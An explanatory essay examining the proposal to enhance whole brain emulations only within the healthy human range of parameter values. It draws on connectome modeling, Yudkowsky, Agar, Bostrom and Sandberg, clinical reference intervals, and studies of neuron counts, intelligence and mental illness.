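# Enhancing brain emulations within the natural human range or beyond it

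## Brain emulations, their parameters and the proposal to stay within the human range

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. It is also called whole brain emulation or, more loosely, mind uploading. Nobody has built one of a human brain. If somebody does, it will have an enormous number of adjustable settings, and people will want to change them to make the emulation remember more, concentrate for longer or reason better than the original brain did. A bad adjustment could leave the emulated person confused or psychotic, or sane but with different desires.

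One cautious proposal is to change a brain emulation's parameters only to values found in healthy people. Exceptional thinkers count as healthy people, so this leaves some room for improvement, though how much depends on how wide the healthy range is. Values outside that range count as unvalidated, meaning that there is no record of healthy people with them and no test that could reveal any harm they cause.

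### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation using a definition that goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting point, but it may do so through any internal process. An emulation produces those outputs by running the same internal causal processes as the original, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model that has learned to write from one person's diary. The model can reproduce the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

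The difference has practical consequences for enhancement. Someone could raise the density of sodium channels in one region of an emulation that includes those channels, but the diary model has nothing corresponding to them. The emulation's level of detail matters too, because an emulation that treats each neuron as a single point with a firing threshold has no sodium channels either.

In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons proposes a lower bar for how much detail is enough: a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, varied cell types (including cells that are not neurons), connections that grow and disappear, neurons with several compartments, chemical modulators that interact, timing in milliseconds, and a virtual body. He wrote in October 2025 that no brain model was fully accurate yet. He also said it was unclear how much accuracy an emulation would need to preserve someone's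 identity.

### The state of the work in late 2026

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Models now connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and reproduce basic movements, though Schons rates their behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. This is partly because the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons, and only for a few minutes.

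In 2024 researchers published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and a Berkeley group turned it into a running model. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that little of the model came from measurement. The connectome showed which neurons connect and through how many synapses, and machine learning predicted from the images which chemical each synapse releases. Every neuron was given the same firing threshold, time constants and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure those quantities cell by cell. Even so, when the model's sugar-sensing neurons are switched on, activity spreads to MN9, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When experimenters used light to activate the corresponding cells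 in live flies, only some of the model's predictions held.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a simulated fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company claims much less in its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The model has no diversity of ion channels, and it largely lacks plasticity, learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger. A handful of neurons that run from the brain towards the body steer separate controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose the mapping between these neurons and the controllers partly by hand. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of the announcement, describes the result as a simplified brain model that picks from a small set of pre-programmed behaviours.

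Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right, at least when a trained interface connects the model to the body. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm connectome to the fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translates worm motor signals into fly leg movements, and the fly body walked. The same caution would apply to an enhanced human emulation that merely seemed fine in conversation.

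Maps of brains keep improving. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026), presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the map has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections, and that hobbyists set it up to play Doom within days. The map is static, so an emulation still needs rules for how the neurons fire and change.

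The mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and researchers have modeled only regions of it. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* gives the example of a column of visual cortex with some 50,000 neurons. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks ambitious given what the fly emulation still lacks.

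The closest thing to a human-scale emulation is a 2024 run at Fudan University in China. According to Schons, it simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The Transmitter's article *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Such imaging cannot distinguish individual neurons, so the "twin" would be closer to a simulation as defined above. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely within the next few decades.

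Most brain models leave out long-term learning, which is probably their worst gap for anyone who wants to enhance emulations. A person's sanity holds up or fails over months and years of new experience. A model whose connections never change could pass every test on its first day, but researchers couldn't learn from it whether a change to its parameters would make it insane months later.

Nobody has changed a parameter in a human emulation and observed the results, so all the evidence on the proposal is indirect. It comes from ordinary people, animals, genes and simplified models.

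### Parameters at three levels

A parameter is any quantity in an emulation that someone can set. Discussions of enhancement often mix very different kinds of quantities, so it helps to distinguish them.

A biophysical example is **ion-channel density**, the number of channel proteins per unit area of a neuron's membrane. These channels let charged atoms through and so govern how readily the neuron fires. An anatomical example is the **number of neurons in a region** such as the hippocampus. At the level of the whole person, an example is **working-memory span**, which testers measure by how many digits someone can hear and repeat back. Span is a trait that results from a great many parameters together, and no emulation would have a single setting for it.

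An emulation would have a great many parameters to adjust, though. Schons estimates that a digital neuron with its synapses usually needs thousands. Even at one thousand per neuron, an emulation of 86 billion neurons would have 86 trillion parameters.

The links between the levels are mostly unknown. Zanichelli and colleagues call the inference of function from structure an unsolved challenge, and add that different parameter settings can often fit the same recordings of neural activity. Anatomy and traits are correlated in some cases, but weakly. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive capacity; Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give about 0.4. Squaring those figures gives the share of the variation in cognitive capacity that is associated with brain size,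 which is between 11 and 16 per cent. An engineer could not predict from a correlation across people how an edit would change one person's mind.

Records of healthy people are richest for traits such as memory, which psychologists have tested for generations, and brain scans provide decent records of anatomy. But the parameters of a detailed emulation are mostly biophysical, and there is little data on those. Electron microscopy, which produces nearly all synapse-level maps, captures very little about how ion channels are distributed, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, and the largest human sample imaged at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Nobody today could follow the proposal to keep every parameter within the healthy human range, because for most of the parameters that range is unknown.

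### Two definitions of enhancement

Whether the proposal counts as enhancing emulations depends on a small difference in wording between two definitions. In 2008, Bostrom and Sandberg defined an enhancement as something that either adds a new capacity or improves some subsystem "beyond its normal healthy state in some individual". The 2021 version, with van der Merwe, replaces the quoted phrase with "beyond its normal healthy range".

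Take a healthy woman who can repeat back five digits, and suppose that an edit to her emulation raises this to eight, a span that other healthy people have. By the 2008 wording that is an enhancement, since the edit takes her memory beyond its healthy state in her. By the 2021 wording it may be no enhancement, since eight digits lies within what healthy human memory does. ("May be", because the range could also mean her own range, from her worst days to her best. The chapter's example of sweat glands that outperform "the normal range" fits the species reading better, without forcing it.)

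The choice affects how much caution the edit seems to call for. Both versions of the chapter open by contrasting therapy, in which a doctor can look for what has broken and repair it, with enhancement, which has to improve a complicated system that already works. Raising a memory span from five to eight falls between the two. Nothing in the woman's memory has broken, but the engineer can copy from working examples of a span of eight, whereas no one has examples of a span of thirty. The 2008 wording is more useful for emulations because it lets people call the edit an enhancement first and then argue about whether staying within the human range makes it safe.

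### The proposal as an argument

Written out in steps, the case for staying inside the range is this:

1. Healthy people have lived with this value of the parameter.
2. So the value is compatible with a sane, working human mind.
3. So an emulation set to this value stays sane and working.
4. No such record exists for values outside the range.

The first step is a matter of fact wherever someone has measured the parameter. The second follows from it if "compatible" means that at least one whole brain has worked with that value. The third is a much stronger claim, because it moves the value into a different brain and assumes that the emulation is faithful enough for the value to have the same effect in software as in tissue. That assumption fails for thresholds in the Berkeley fly model, which uses a single threshold for every neuron. Raising it would shift every cell in the brain at once,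 and no two real flies differ in that way.

The fourth step is that nobody has found out whether a value just past the edge of the human range is harmful. This gives no reason to think that it is, so people who support the proposal need a further reason to treat such values as dangerous.

Nobody seems to have published this argument explicitly about emulations. Its parts come from writers who were mostly thinking about biological humans: Eliezer Yudkowsky on the fragility of brains, Nicholas Agar on how far enhancement should go, and Bostrom and Sandberg on why evolution has not already produced such enhancements.

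### Yudkowsky's box

Yudkowsky, who writes mainly about artificial intelligence and calls himself a transhumanist, gives the missing reason for fearing the unknown. He argues against inferring that, because the frontal cortex grew relative to the rest of the brain as humans evolved from their ape ancestors, enlarging it further would produce something better than human.

His reply starts from Williams syndrome, in which a stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. People with it are extraordinarily sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers. They do badly on most cognitive tasks, and some never learn basic arithmetic, yet their speech is often fluent and their vocabulary large. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, whom Yudkowsky follows here, points out that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual in these brains while the frontal lobes are of normal size. Frontal signals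 therefore have more influence than they should, and attention to people and words crowds out other things. On this account, Williams syndrome is an existing example of a disorder caused by a frontal cortex too large for the rest of the brain.

More generally, he argues that evolution has tested human brains billions of times, but testing makes a system robust only under the conditions tested, which here are the parameter ranges found in our ancestors. A design sometimes works outside those ranges, but quite often it breaks. He cites psychosis as evidence that the limits are close, since a chemical imbalance too subtle for researchers to pin down can apparently convince an ordinary student that everyone around him is part of a conspiracy.

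Most importantly for the proposal, each part of the brain evolved alongside the other parts and is adapted to working with them. Natural selection acted on the frontal cortex only in brains whose parietal cortex, cerebellum and dopamine system were of roughly the usual kind. Changing any one of these puts every part that depends on it in conditions in which it did not evolve.

Yudkowsky allows that one change may work, but argues that each further change is riskier because it starts from a brain that is already outside its normal range and has used up some of its tolerance. As a made-up example, if each of six changes carries an independent 5 per cent risk of breaking something, the chance of getting through all six is about 74 per cent. If the risk instead climbs by 5 points each time, from 5 per cent for the first change to 30 per cent for the sixth, the chance falls to about 31 per cent.

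An emulation would make backups and trial copies easy, but he doubts that they would be enough. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to show, and a person's goals might drift so gradually over many small edits that she never noticed. He rejects the idea that a brain has parameters that can be adjusted independently, but he thinks a sufficiently capable intelligence could still enhance one by altering a part and adjusting the others that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

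The Williams syndrome example is Deacon's interpretation of a condition that also changes much else in the brain and body, and Yudkowsky treats the link from frontal signals to fluent speech as a guess. He also says that his remarks on the chemistry of psychosis are second-hand. The claim that fragility accumulates is an argument from how evolved systems ought to behave, and no measurements support it. It is plausible, but nobody knows how steeply the risk would rise.

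Deacon's box of ranges supports the fourth step, and his example of Williams syndrome makes that step persuasive. But the same example counts against the third step if "the range" means the range of each parameter taken alone, which is a further problem for anyone who wants to rest the proposal on him. As he describes the syndrome, the frontal lobes are not oversized. Their size alone would pass a check against the healthy range, and the trouble comes from the proportion between them and a shrunken posterior cortex. An engineer who started from an ordinary brain and checked each region separately would not detect the problem from the size of the frontal lobes.

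### Agar's line between moderate and radical

The philosopher Agar draws a similar boundary for other reasons. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) describes the position he takes in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). Agar accepts some moderate enhancement, which improves significant attributes and abilities to a level within or just beyond what is currently possible for human beings. He rejects all radical enhancement, which improves them to a level far beyond that.

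According to Brennan, he has three main worries. First, a radically enhanced person would find her earlier life dull and irrelevant, and would lose her connection to it so completely that her past self would be as good as dead. Second, beings with vastly greater capacities might come to have a higher moral status than ordinary people, and might then treat them as people now treat laboratory animals. Third, unenhanced scientists could no longer understand the best science, and unenhanced spectators could no longer see themselves in the best athletes.

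None of this depends on the enhanced mind going wrong. Agar's radically enhanced scientist is very good at science. His case for staying close to the human range would survive a proof that every step beyond it was medically safe, which makes him an ally of the proposal's conclusion and a bystander to its four steps. His line is also in a slightly different place. He allows "just beyond", where the proposal stops at the edge. And he measures abilities, where an engineer sets parameters, so an emulation whose every parameter lay within the healthy range could still turn out radical by his standard if the combined effect were large enough. (Brennan's own view is that many moderate steps could lead safely to a radical end.)

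### The evolutionary optimality challenge

The third source turns the suspicion of tampering into a question about a particular change. Bostrom and Sandberg call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the proposed intervention would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? The wording in the 2021 version is "beneficial enhancement", which is more precise because an enhancement can be undesirable in both versions. If there is no good answer, the proposed change probably has a hidden drawback. Yudkowsky mentions drugs that improve memory by boosting acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain. If more acetylcholine had only upsides, why doesn't the brain already make more?

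There are three kinds of good answer. The first, *changed tradeoffs*, is that evolution made a compromise suited to conditions that no longer hold. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a newborn's head. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both limits, so an intervention that modestly increased brain growth would pass the test. The second answer, *value discordance*, is that evolution favoured whatever left more descendants, while people want other things as well. The third is that evolution never had the means to build the feature, however useful it would have been. This answer was called *evolutionary restrictions* in 2008 and "evolutionary incapacity" in 2021. Bostrom and colleagues advise care with it, because evolution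 has often done with primitive means what engineers still cannot do.

The test can also be inconclusive, as with stimulants that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and researchers understand its other functions poorly. The stimulants would look attractive if saving energy were sleep's only function, but under the heuristic, caution is warranted until someone knows what a person would give up by taking them.

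For a value inside the healthy range, the answer to the challenge is that some of us *have* evolved to be that way. The value may not have spread to everybody because it has a drawback in some bodies or some circumstances, but that drawback has not been disastrous for the people who have the value now. This is an advantage over a value that nobody has ever had, and it is probably the best support for the first two steps of the argument.

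For parameter values outside the human range, the challenge supports the proposal less than one might expect. An emulation doesn't need food or have to fit through a birth canal. If limits of that kind kept a parameter within its range in living people, an emulation might work better with that parameter set some way beyond the range. For nearly all of the hundred trillion parameters, however, nobody yet knows whether the range ends because of such limits or because the mind stops working beyond it.

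## The healthy human range and where exceptional thinkers fall in it

Suppose an engineer wants to give an emulation 30 billion neurons in its neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that reasoning and language largely depend on. Under the proposal, she would have to check whether that number falls within the healthy human range. But people use "range" in at least three ways, and the answer could depend on which one she uses.

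The most permissive range runs from the lowest to the highest value recorded in a healthy person. It includes exceptional thinkers as long as somebody has measured them, so the proposal needs something like this definition. But the edges of the range depend on how many people researchers have measured. If a quantity follows a bell curve, the highest value will lie, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of spread) above the mean among 100 people, and nearly 5 SD above it among a million. A single faulty measurement or one person with an unnoticed illness can also move an edge.

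Doctors use a narrower range. Timbrell (2024) explains in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that before the 1960s each laboratory worked out "normal" values from its own loosely chosen patients. In 1969 Gräsbeck and Saris proposed measuring a properly defined group of healthy people and taking the middle 95 per cent of their results, which laboratories now call the reference interval. The usual guideline asks for at least 120 people, of whom three will fall beyond each end. No theory favours 95 per cent over other figures, but it corresponds to about 2 SD either side of the mean, which seemed wide enough.

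This range suits the proposal badly because it excludes the top 2.5 per cent of healthy people on every measure. If a parameter is closely related to ability, many of the exceptional thinkers will be in that excluded group.

"Range" can also mean the values found in people of the same age, sex and perhaps ancestry as the original person. Timbrell gives the example of vitamin B12. Black people tend to have higher concentrations of it, but laboratories have taken their intervals mainly from white populations, so doctors have probably missed deficiencies in Black patients. For brains, age matters a great deal. *Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) reports that the volume of grey matter in the cortex peaks at about six years old, so a value copied from a healthy six-year-old could be far out of range for a woman of sixty. But matching makes the groups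 small. Eight age bands, two sexes and five ancestries make 80 groups, and 120 people in each would mean measuring 9,600 people for every parameter.

### Almost everyone is out of range somewhere

The central 95 per cent works tolerably as a healthy range for a single blood test, but it fails as a rule for whole brains because they have many measures. If a healthy person has a 95 per cent chance of falling inside each interval, and the measures are independent, the chance of falling inside all *n* intervals is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is 60 per cent for ten measures and 36 per cent for 20, so with 20 measures, 64 per cent of healthy people fall outside at least one interval. With 100 measures, 99.4 per cent do. An engineer who insisted on the central 95 per cent for every parameter would have to reject the unedited emulation of almost any healthy person.

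She could try wider intervals. Timbrell cites an argument by Jørgensen and colleagues for widening them to 99.9 per cent, which over ten tests cuts the chance of a false alarm from 40 per cent to 1 per cent. But with 1,000 tests the chance rises to 63 per cent. For 95 per cent of healthy people to pass on all of an emulation's 86 trillion or so parameters, each interval would have to exclude fewer than one healthy person in a quadrillion. On a bell curve, that means extending about 8 SD either side of the mean. Nobody could check such a limit, since only about a hundred billion people have ever lived.

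These figures assume that the measures are independent, but real measures are often correlated. Correlation concentrates the outliers in fewer people, because a person who is unusual on one measure tends to be unusual on related ones. *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods* (Kutsal Mergen and Karahan, 2025) simulated results for two blood tests used to diagnose anaemia. If the tests were independent, 9.75 per cent of healthy people would fall outside at least one interval. The share was about 9.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.3 and about 7.8 per cent at 0.8, so even a strong correlation between two tests removes only part of the problem.

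Segal, Parkes and colleagues (2023), in *Regional, circuit and network heterogeneity of brain abnormalities in psychiatric disorders*, divided the brain into 1,032 regions and used scans of 1,196 healthy people to predict the volume of grey matter in each region from a person's age, sex and scanning site. They compared these predictions with scans of 269 other healthy people and 1,294 people with one of six psychiatric diagnoses. They called a volume extreme if it was more than 2.6 SD from the prediction. On a bell curve, about one person in 200 would be extremely high in any given region, and about one in 200 extremely low.

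In every group, including the healthy one, more than 75 per cent of people had at least one extremely small brain region. If the sizes of the regions had been independent, the figure would have been about 99 per cent. The proportion was only about 5 to 12 per cent higher among people with depression, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or obsessive–compulsive disorder than among the healthy controls. The extremely small regions also varied from person to person. No region was extremely small in more than 3 per cent of the controls, or in more than 7 per cent of any group of patients. An extreme value somewhere in a person's brain is therefore almost no evidence that the person is ill.

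An engineer might respond by playing safe and pulling every parameter towards the average, but when Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, compared 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel on ten body measurements that matter for clothing, he found no one who was average on all ten. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 SD of the mean, which on most of the measurements takes in roughly a quarter of the men. There were 1,055 men of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of the 302 had average sleeve length too. Only 28 men were average on the first five measurements.

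Body measurements are somewhat correlated, so more men got through Daniels's first five rounds than the six or so expected if the measurements had been unrelated. But the correlation was far too weak to leave anyone at the end. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the two men who had got through nine rounds, and only 62 fell in the middle 40 per cent of the population.

Daniels's result implies that almost certainly nobody has ever had a brain that was average on every parameter, so by the proposal's own reasoning, a brain built that way would have no track record of health. The result doesn't show that healthy people fall outside reference intervals, because Daniels used a much narrower band than doctors do.

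### How widely healthy brains differ

The engineer therefore cannot define the healthy range as the central 95 per cent of values, at least not when applying that rule to each parameter of a whole brain. The remaining options are to use the recorded extremes or the values of similar people, and both require measurements of healthy brains.

*Neocortical neuron number in humans* (Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997), the classic study of neuron numbers in the neocortex, estimated the totals in 94 Danish brains by counting cells in tissue samples and scaling up. Women averaged 19 billion neurons and men 23 billion, and both sexes lost about a tenth over adult life. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014), individual totals ranged from 14.7 to 32.0 billion, a more than twofold difference between healthy people. Thirty billion is within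 that range, though it is much further above the average for women than for men.

Ninety-four brains is fewer than the 120 people that laboratories want when they set the healthy range for one blood test. The neuron count also depends on the counting method. In *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues studied brains from 43 cognitively healthy people. They used the isotropic fractionator, which breaks tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei so that researchers can count the ones that carry a marker for neurons. They found an average of 10.2 billion neurons, about half the Danish figure.

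The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three such studies, which found ranges of 10 to 25 billion, 14.7 to 32 billion and 7.2 to 14.4 billion. The third study has the same average as Castro-Fonseca's, and its highest count is below the lowest count in the Danish brains. Two healthy populations are unlikely to differ so much that their ranges don't overlap, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in counting. The engineer's 30 billion is high but healthy by the Danish counts, and more than double the highest count in the third study.

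She also cannot take the spread within one study at face value. Timbrell points out that every measurement contains some error, which widens the spread. Some of the people with the highest counts will have fewer neurons than recorded.

Data on the number of neurons in the whole brain are even scarcer, and the healthy human range is currently based on nine people. Scientists routinely write that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to a 2009 study of four men, whose counts he reconstructs as about 79 to 95 billion. He found only one other study of the total, in which five elderly women had between 62 and 72 billion. Because the samples are so small, he can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion for the men and between 61 and 73 billion for the women, and he sees no clear explanation for the difference.

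Volume is much easier to measure, because scanners can measure it in living people. Bethlehem and colleagues pooled 123,984 scans of 101,457 people, from before birth to the age of 100. They used the scans of healthy people to draw charts like the ones doctors use to follow a child's height. The charts show the median and the central 95 per cent for each age and sex, for the main tissues of the brain, and similar curves exist for 34 regions of the cortex. These charts are the best available source for comparing a value with those of similar people. *White matter micro- and macrostructure brain charts for the human lifespan* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides similar charts for the brain's long-distance wiring, based on scans of 35,120 healthy people, with separate curves for 72 pathways.

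Even large samples give different results. White matter volume peaks at about 29 in Bethlehem's charts and at 34 in Kim's. Bethlehem and colleagues also warn that scanners and software affect the results, and that the people in MRI studies don't represent the world's population. A more basic difficulty for emulation is that an engineer would set a region's volume only indirectly, through the number and size of its cells, the space between them and the amount of wiring that connects them. Brain weight can also be a poor guide to the number of neurons. Among the brains of Goriely's five women, the lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion.

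### Quantities without a measured range

Electrical properties are harder to measure than volumes or cell counts because the cells have to be alive. Researchers get living human neurons mostly from surgery. To reach a tumour or the source of a patient's seizures, surgeons sometimes must remove a piece of cortex that looks healthy, and a laboratory can keep slices of it alive for hours or longer. Researchers fill single neurons with dye to trace their branches, and pass current into them to see how readily and how fast they fire.

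This is the closest thing we have to data on the biophysical parameters of a human brain, but it doesn't establish a healthy range. The donors all had a brain disease serious enough to need surgery, and many had spent years on drugs that act on ion channels. The tissue comes mostly from the temporal lobe, where surgeons often operate for epilepsy. Each patient contributes a handful of neurons out of billions, so a difference between two patients may only reflect which cells researchers sampled. No ethics committee would let researchers take the same tissue from healthy volunteers, including exceptional thinkers.

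As a result, nobody has measured the healthy human range for the density of each type of ion channel in each type of cell, the strength of individual synapses, the rules by which those strengths change with experience, or the firing thresholds of neurons across the brain. *Aging and the human neocortex* estimates that the neocortex contains about 150 trillion synapses, but an engineer can't tell from that total how much any one connection may vary within the healthy range.

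### What an engineer could copy from an exceptional brain

Supporters of the proposal hope to enhance an emulation with values from exceptional thinkers. This requires knowing those values, and the obvious place to look for them is the brain of a genius.

The famous case is Albert Einstein's brain, which the pathologist Thomas Harvey removed in 1955, kept and cut into blocks. Marian Diamond and colleagues (1985) compared a few areas with the same areas in a small group of other men. In one area of the left parietal lobe, Einstein had significantly more glial cells (the cells that support and insulate neurons) per neuron. Sandra Witelson and colleagues (1999) reported that his parietal lobes were unusually wide, although his brain was no heavier than average. Both findings attracted attention because the parietal lobes have a role in spatial and mathematical thinking.

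Neither finding gives an engineer much to copy. Einstein was 76 when he died, older than the typical man in Diamond's comparison group, and the number of glial cells changes with age. Walløe and colleagues report that the number of oligodendrocytes, one major type of glial cell, falls by 27 per cent over adult life. Comparing several areas of the brain also makes a false alarm more likely. Someone who compares a brain with a control group in four areas, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Three quarters of the healthy controls that Segal and colleagues scanned had an extreme region somewhere, so it is unsurprising that Einstein's brain had unusual features. Nor can one brain establish a link between wide parietal lobes and physics. To do that, someone would have to find them in many good physicists and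 less often in everyone else.

Studies of more ordinary variation avoid that problem. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) studied brain tissue removed during surgery from a few dozen patients who had also taken IQ tests. Patients with higher scores tended to have neurons with longer, more elaborate branches and electrical spikes that stayed fast during repeated firing. A computer model suggested that larger branching trees speed up the spikes, which lets a cell follow rapidly changing input more precisely.

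These samples are too small to show how strong the relationship is. If 25 patients show a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.75. Heyer and colleagues (2022) also studied surgical tissue and found a similar pattern for verbal ability in the left temporal lobe. In patients with higher scores, the neurons in the relevant layers were also further apart. A fixed volume can hold larger neurons or more of them, and this evidence favours larger ones, which complicates any plan to enhance an emulation by adding neurons.

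Michael Schirner and colleagues (2023) come closer to what an engineer would want, because they used models that can be adjusted. They built a simplified brain model for each of several hundred people and adjusted the balance between excitation and inhibition until the model's activity resembled that person's scans. People who did better on a reasoning test solved easy problems faster but took longer over hard ones. In the models, more synchronised brain regions produced slower decisions with fewer mistakes. So it isn't clear that an engineer should want a faster brain. However, the models treat a whole region as one unit, and the balance they adjust is an average over millions of cells, so an engineer with a detailed emulation wouldn't know which cells to change.

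### What a larger brain predicts

Brain volume is probably the best-studied physical correlate of intelligence, but even brain volume is only weakly related to IQ. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) pooled the results of many earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.24, lower than the 0.33 that Bostrom and Sandberg cite.

IQ tests have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Given the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, the best guess for someone whose brain is 2 SD larger than average is an IQ about 7 points above the mean (2 × 0.24 × 15). Volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in IQ (0.24 squared), so IQ among people with brains this large still has an SD of about 14.6 points. About three in ten of them score below 100.

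The reverse calculation gives a worse result for the proposal. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or higher, which is at least 3 SD above the mean. With a correlation of 0.24, people at 145 should have brains that are on average 0.72 SD larger than the mean (3 × 0.24), which is well within the healthy range. If an engineer gave an ordinary emulation their typical brain volume, the predicted gain would be 2.6 IQ points (0.72 × 0.24 × 15), about a seventeenth of the 45-point difference between them and the average person.

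This follows from any weak correlation. People at the top of a trait are usually unexceptional on each of its weak correlates, but they share a large number of small advantages. Applied to volume alone, the proposal is cautious but offers little. It becomes interesting if the engineer copies many such parameters at once, but the resulting brain then differs from the original in many ways.

### Why changing the parameter might do nothing

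Even the 2.6 points are optimistic, because enlarging a brain may not have the effect the correlation suggests. The correlation comes from comparing people who also differ in other ways, whereas an edit would change only the size of one person's brain.

Brain volume and IQ may have common causes. Good childhood nutrition or some genes could raise both, in which case enlarging an adult's brain would give her none of the benefit. Ability may also affect anatomy. Someone who does well at school stays in education longer and reads more, and learning alters the brain. The long branches on the neurons of Goriounova's high-scoring patients might be the result of decades of mental work. If so, an engineer who lengthened the branches in another person's emulation would reproduce an effect of learning without giving that person what the patients had learned.

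A man with 28 billion neurons in his neocortex has had most of them since birth, and they formed and lost connections throughout his childhood. An engineer who adds five billion neurons to an adult's emulation, however, has to decide what to connect them to and how strongly. Nobody knows how to make those choices, and the correlation between brain size and IQ contains no information about them.

Comparing the sexes is a useful check on the idea that more neurons mean more intelligence. Men in the Danish sample had on average 4 billion more neocortical neurons than women, yet men and women have about the same average IQ score. This evidence is imperfect, because test designers partly balance the questions to avoid a difference. *Aging and the human neocortex* notes that the functional relevance of these differences in neuron number is unknown. Still, the comparison with men would predict roughly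 no gain for a woman given 4 billion extra neurons.

An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose an edit adds 10 points to the IQ of 60 per cent of people and takes 5 points from the other 40 per cent. The average gain is 4 points, and researchers running a large trial would judge the edit a success. An engineer editing the emulation of a particular person needs to know which group that person belongs to.

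Some of the correlates probably affect ability. Faster, more precise neurons are a plausible candidate, because Goriounova's computer model suggests how they would help. But only an experiment that changed a single parameter could show whether that parameter affects ability. Nobody can change only the volume of a living person's brain. An engineer could run such an experiment much more easily with two copies of an emulation, and would learn what the parameter does in that emulation.

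### If the value is good, why is it rare?

A rare value may have drawbacks that matter to anyone copying it. If it made people cleverer without any drawbacks, one might expect it to have become common. This is the evolutionary optimality challenge on a smaller scale.

An exceptional trait can be rare simply because it requires many common parameter values to occur together. Suppose a trait depends on 20 independent parameters, and half the population has the favourable value of each. Only about six people in a thousand will have 16 or more favourable values. Those people are exceptional, although each of their values is as common as its alternative. The rarity of the trait is then no evidence that any of the values has a drawback. There is more reason to suspect a drawback when the value of a single parameter is itself rare.

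People often suspect that exceptional intelligence raises the risk of mental illness, and one well-known study seems to confirm it. Ruth Karpinski and colleagues (2018) surveyed several thousand members of American Mensa, which admits people who score in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test. The members reported mood and anxiety disorders at far higher rates than the national average.

Camille Williams and colleagues (2022) used the UK Biobank, a health study with about half a million volunteers, to compare people whose test scores were at least 2 SD above the mean with people nearer the middle. Unlike in the Mensa findings, the high scorers did not have more mental disorders overall, and they had less general anxiety and less post-traumatic stress. They did report more allergies, as the Mensa members had.

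How people entered the two samples can explain much of the disagreement. Very few people who could join Mensa do so, and those who do may be unusual in other respects. Some will have taken an intelligence test because they were already seeing a psychologist about some difficulty, and some will have joined because they were lonely. Suppose that 10 per cent of 100,000 highly intelligent people have an anxiety disorder, the same rate as in everyone else. If 2 per cent of the healthy people and 5 per cent of the anxious people join Mensa, it will have 1,800 healthy members and 500 anxious ones. Almost 22 per cent of members then have the disorder, although high intelligence did nothing to cause it. If anxious members are also more willing to answer a survey about anxiety, the rate among respondents will be higher still.

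Karpinski and colleagues also had to compare their members with national statistics that other researchers had collected in other ways, whereas Williams and colleagues had the same kind of data on everyone. The Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than the population, and people with severe schizophrenia are unlikely to volunteer. But this bias affects high scorers and average scorers alike, unless illness keeps clever people away more than others. For common conditions such as anxiety, the Biobank result deserves far more weight than Karpinski's.

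High intelligence may carry a greater risk of bipolar disorder. James MacCabe and colleagues (2010) followed Swedish pupils through national records and found that those with the highest school grades were more likely than those with average grades to be hospitalised for it later. Few people in either group were. Good grades depend on drive as well as intelligence, so a tendency towards mania might have helped some of these pupils at school.

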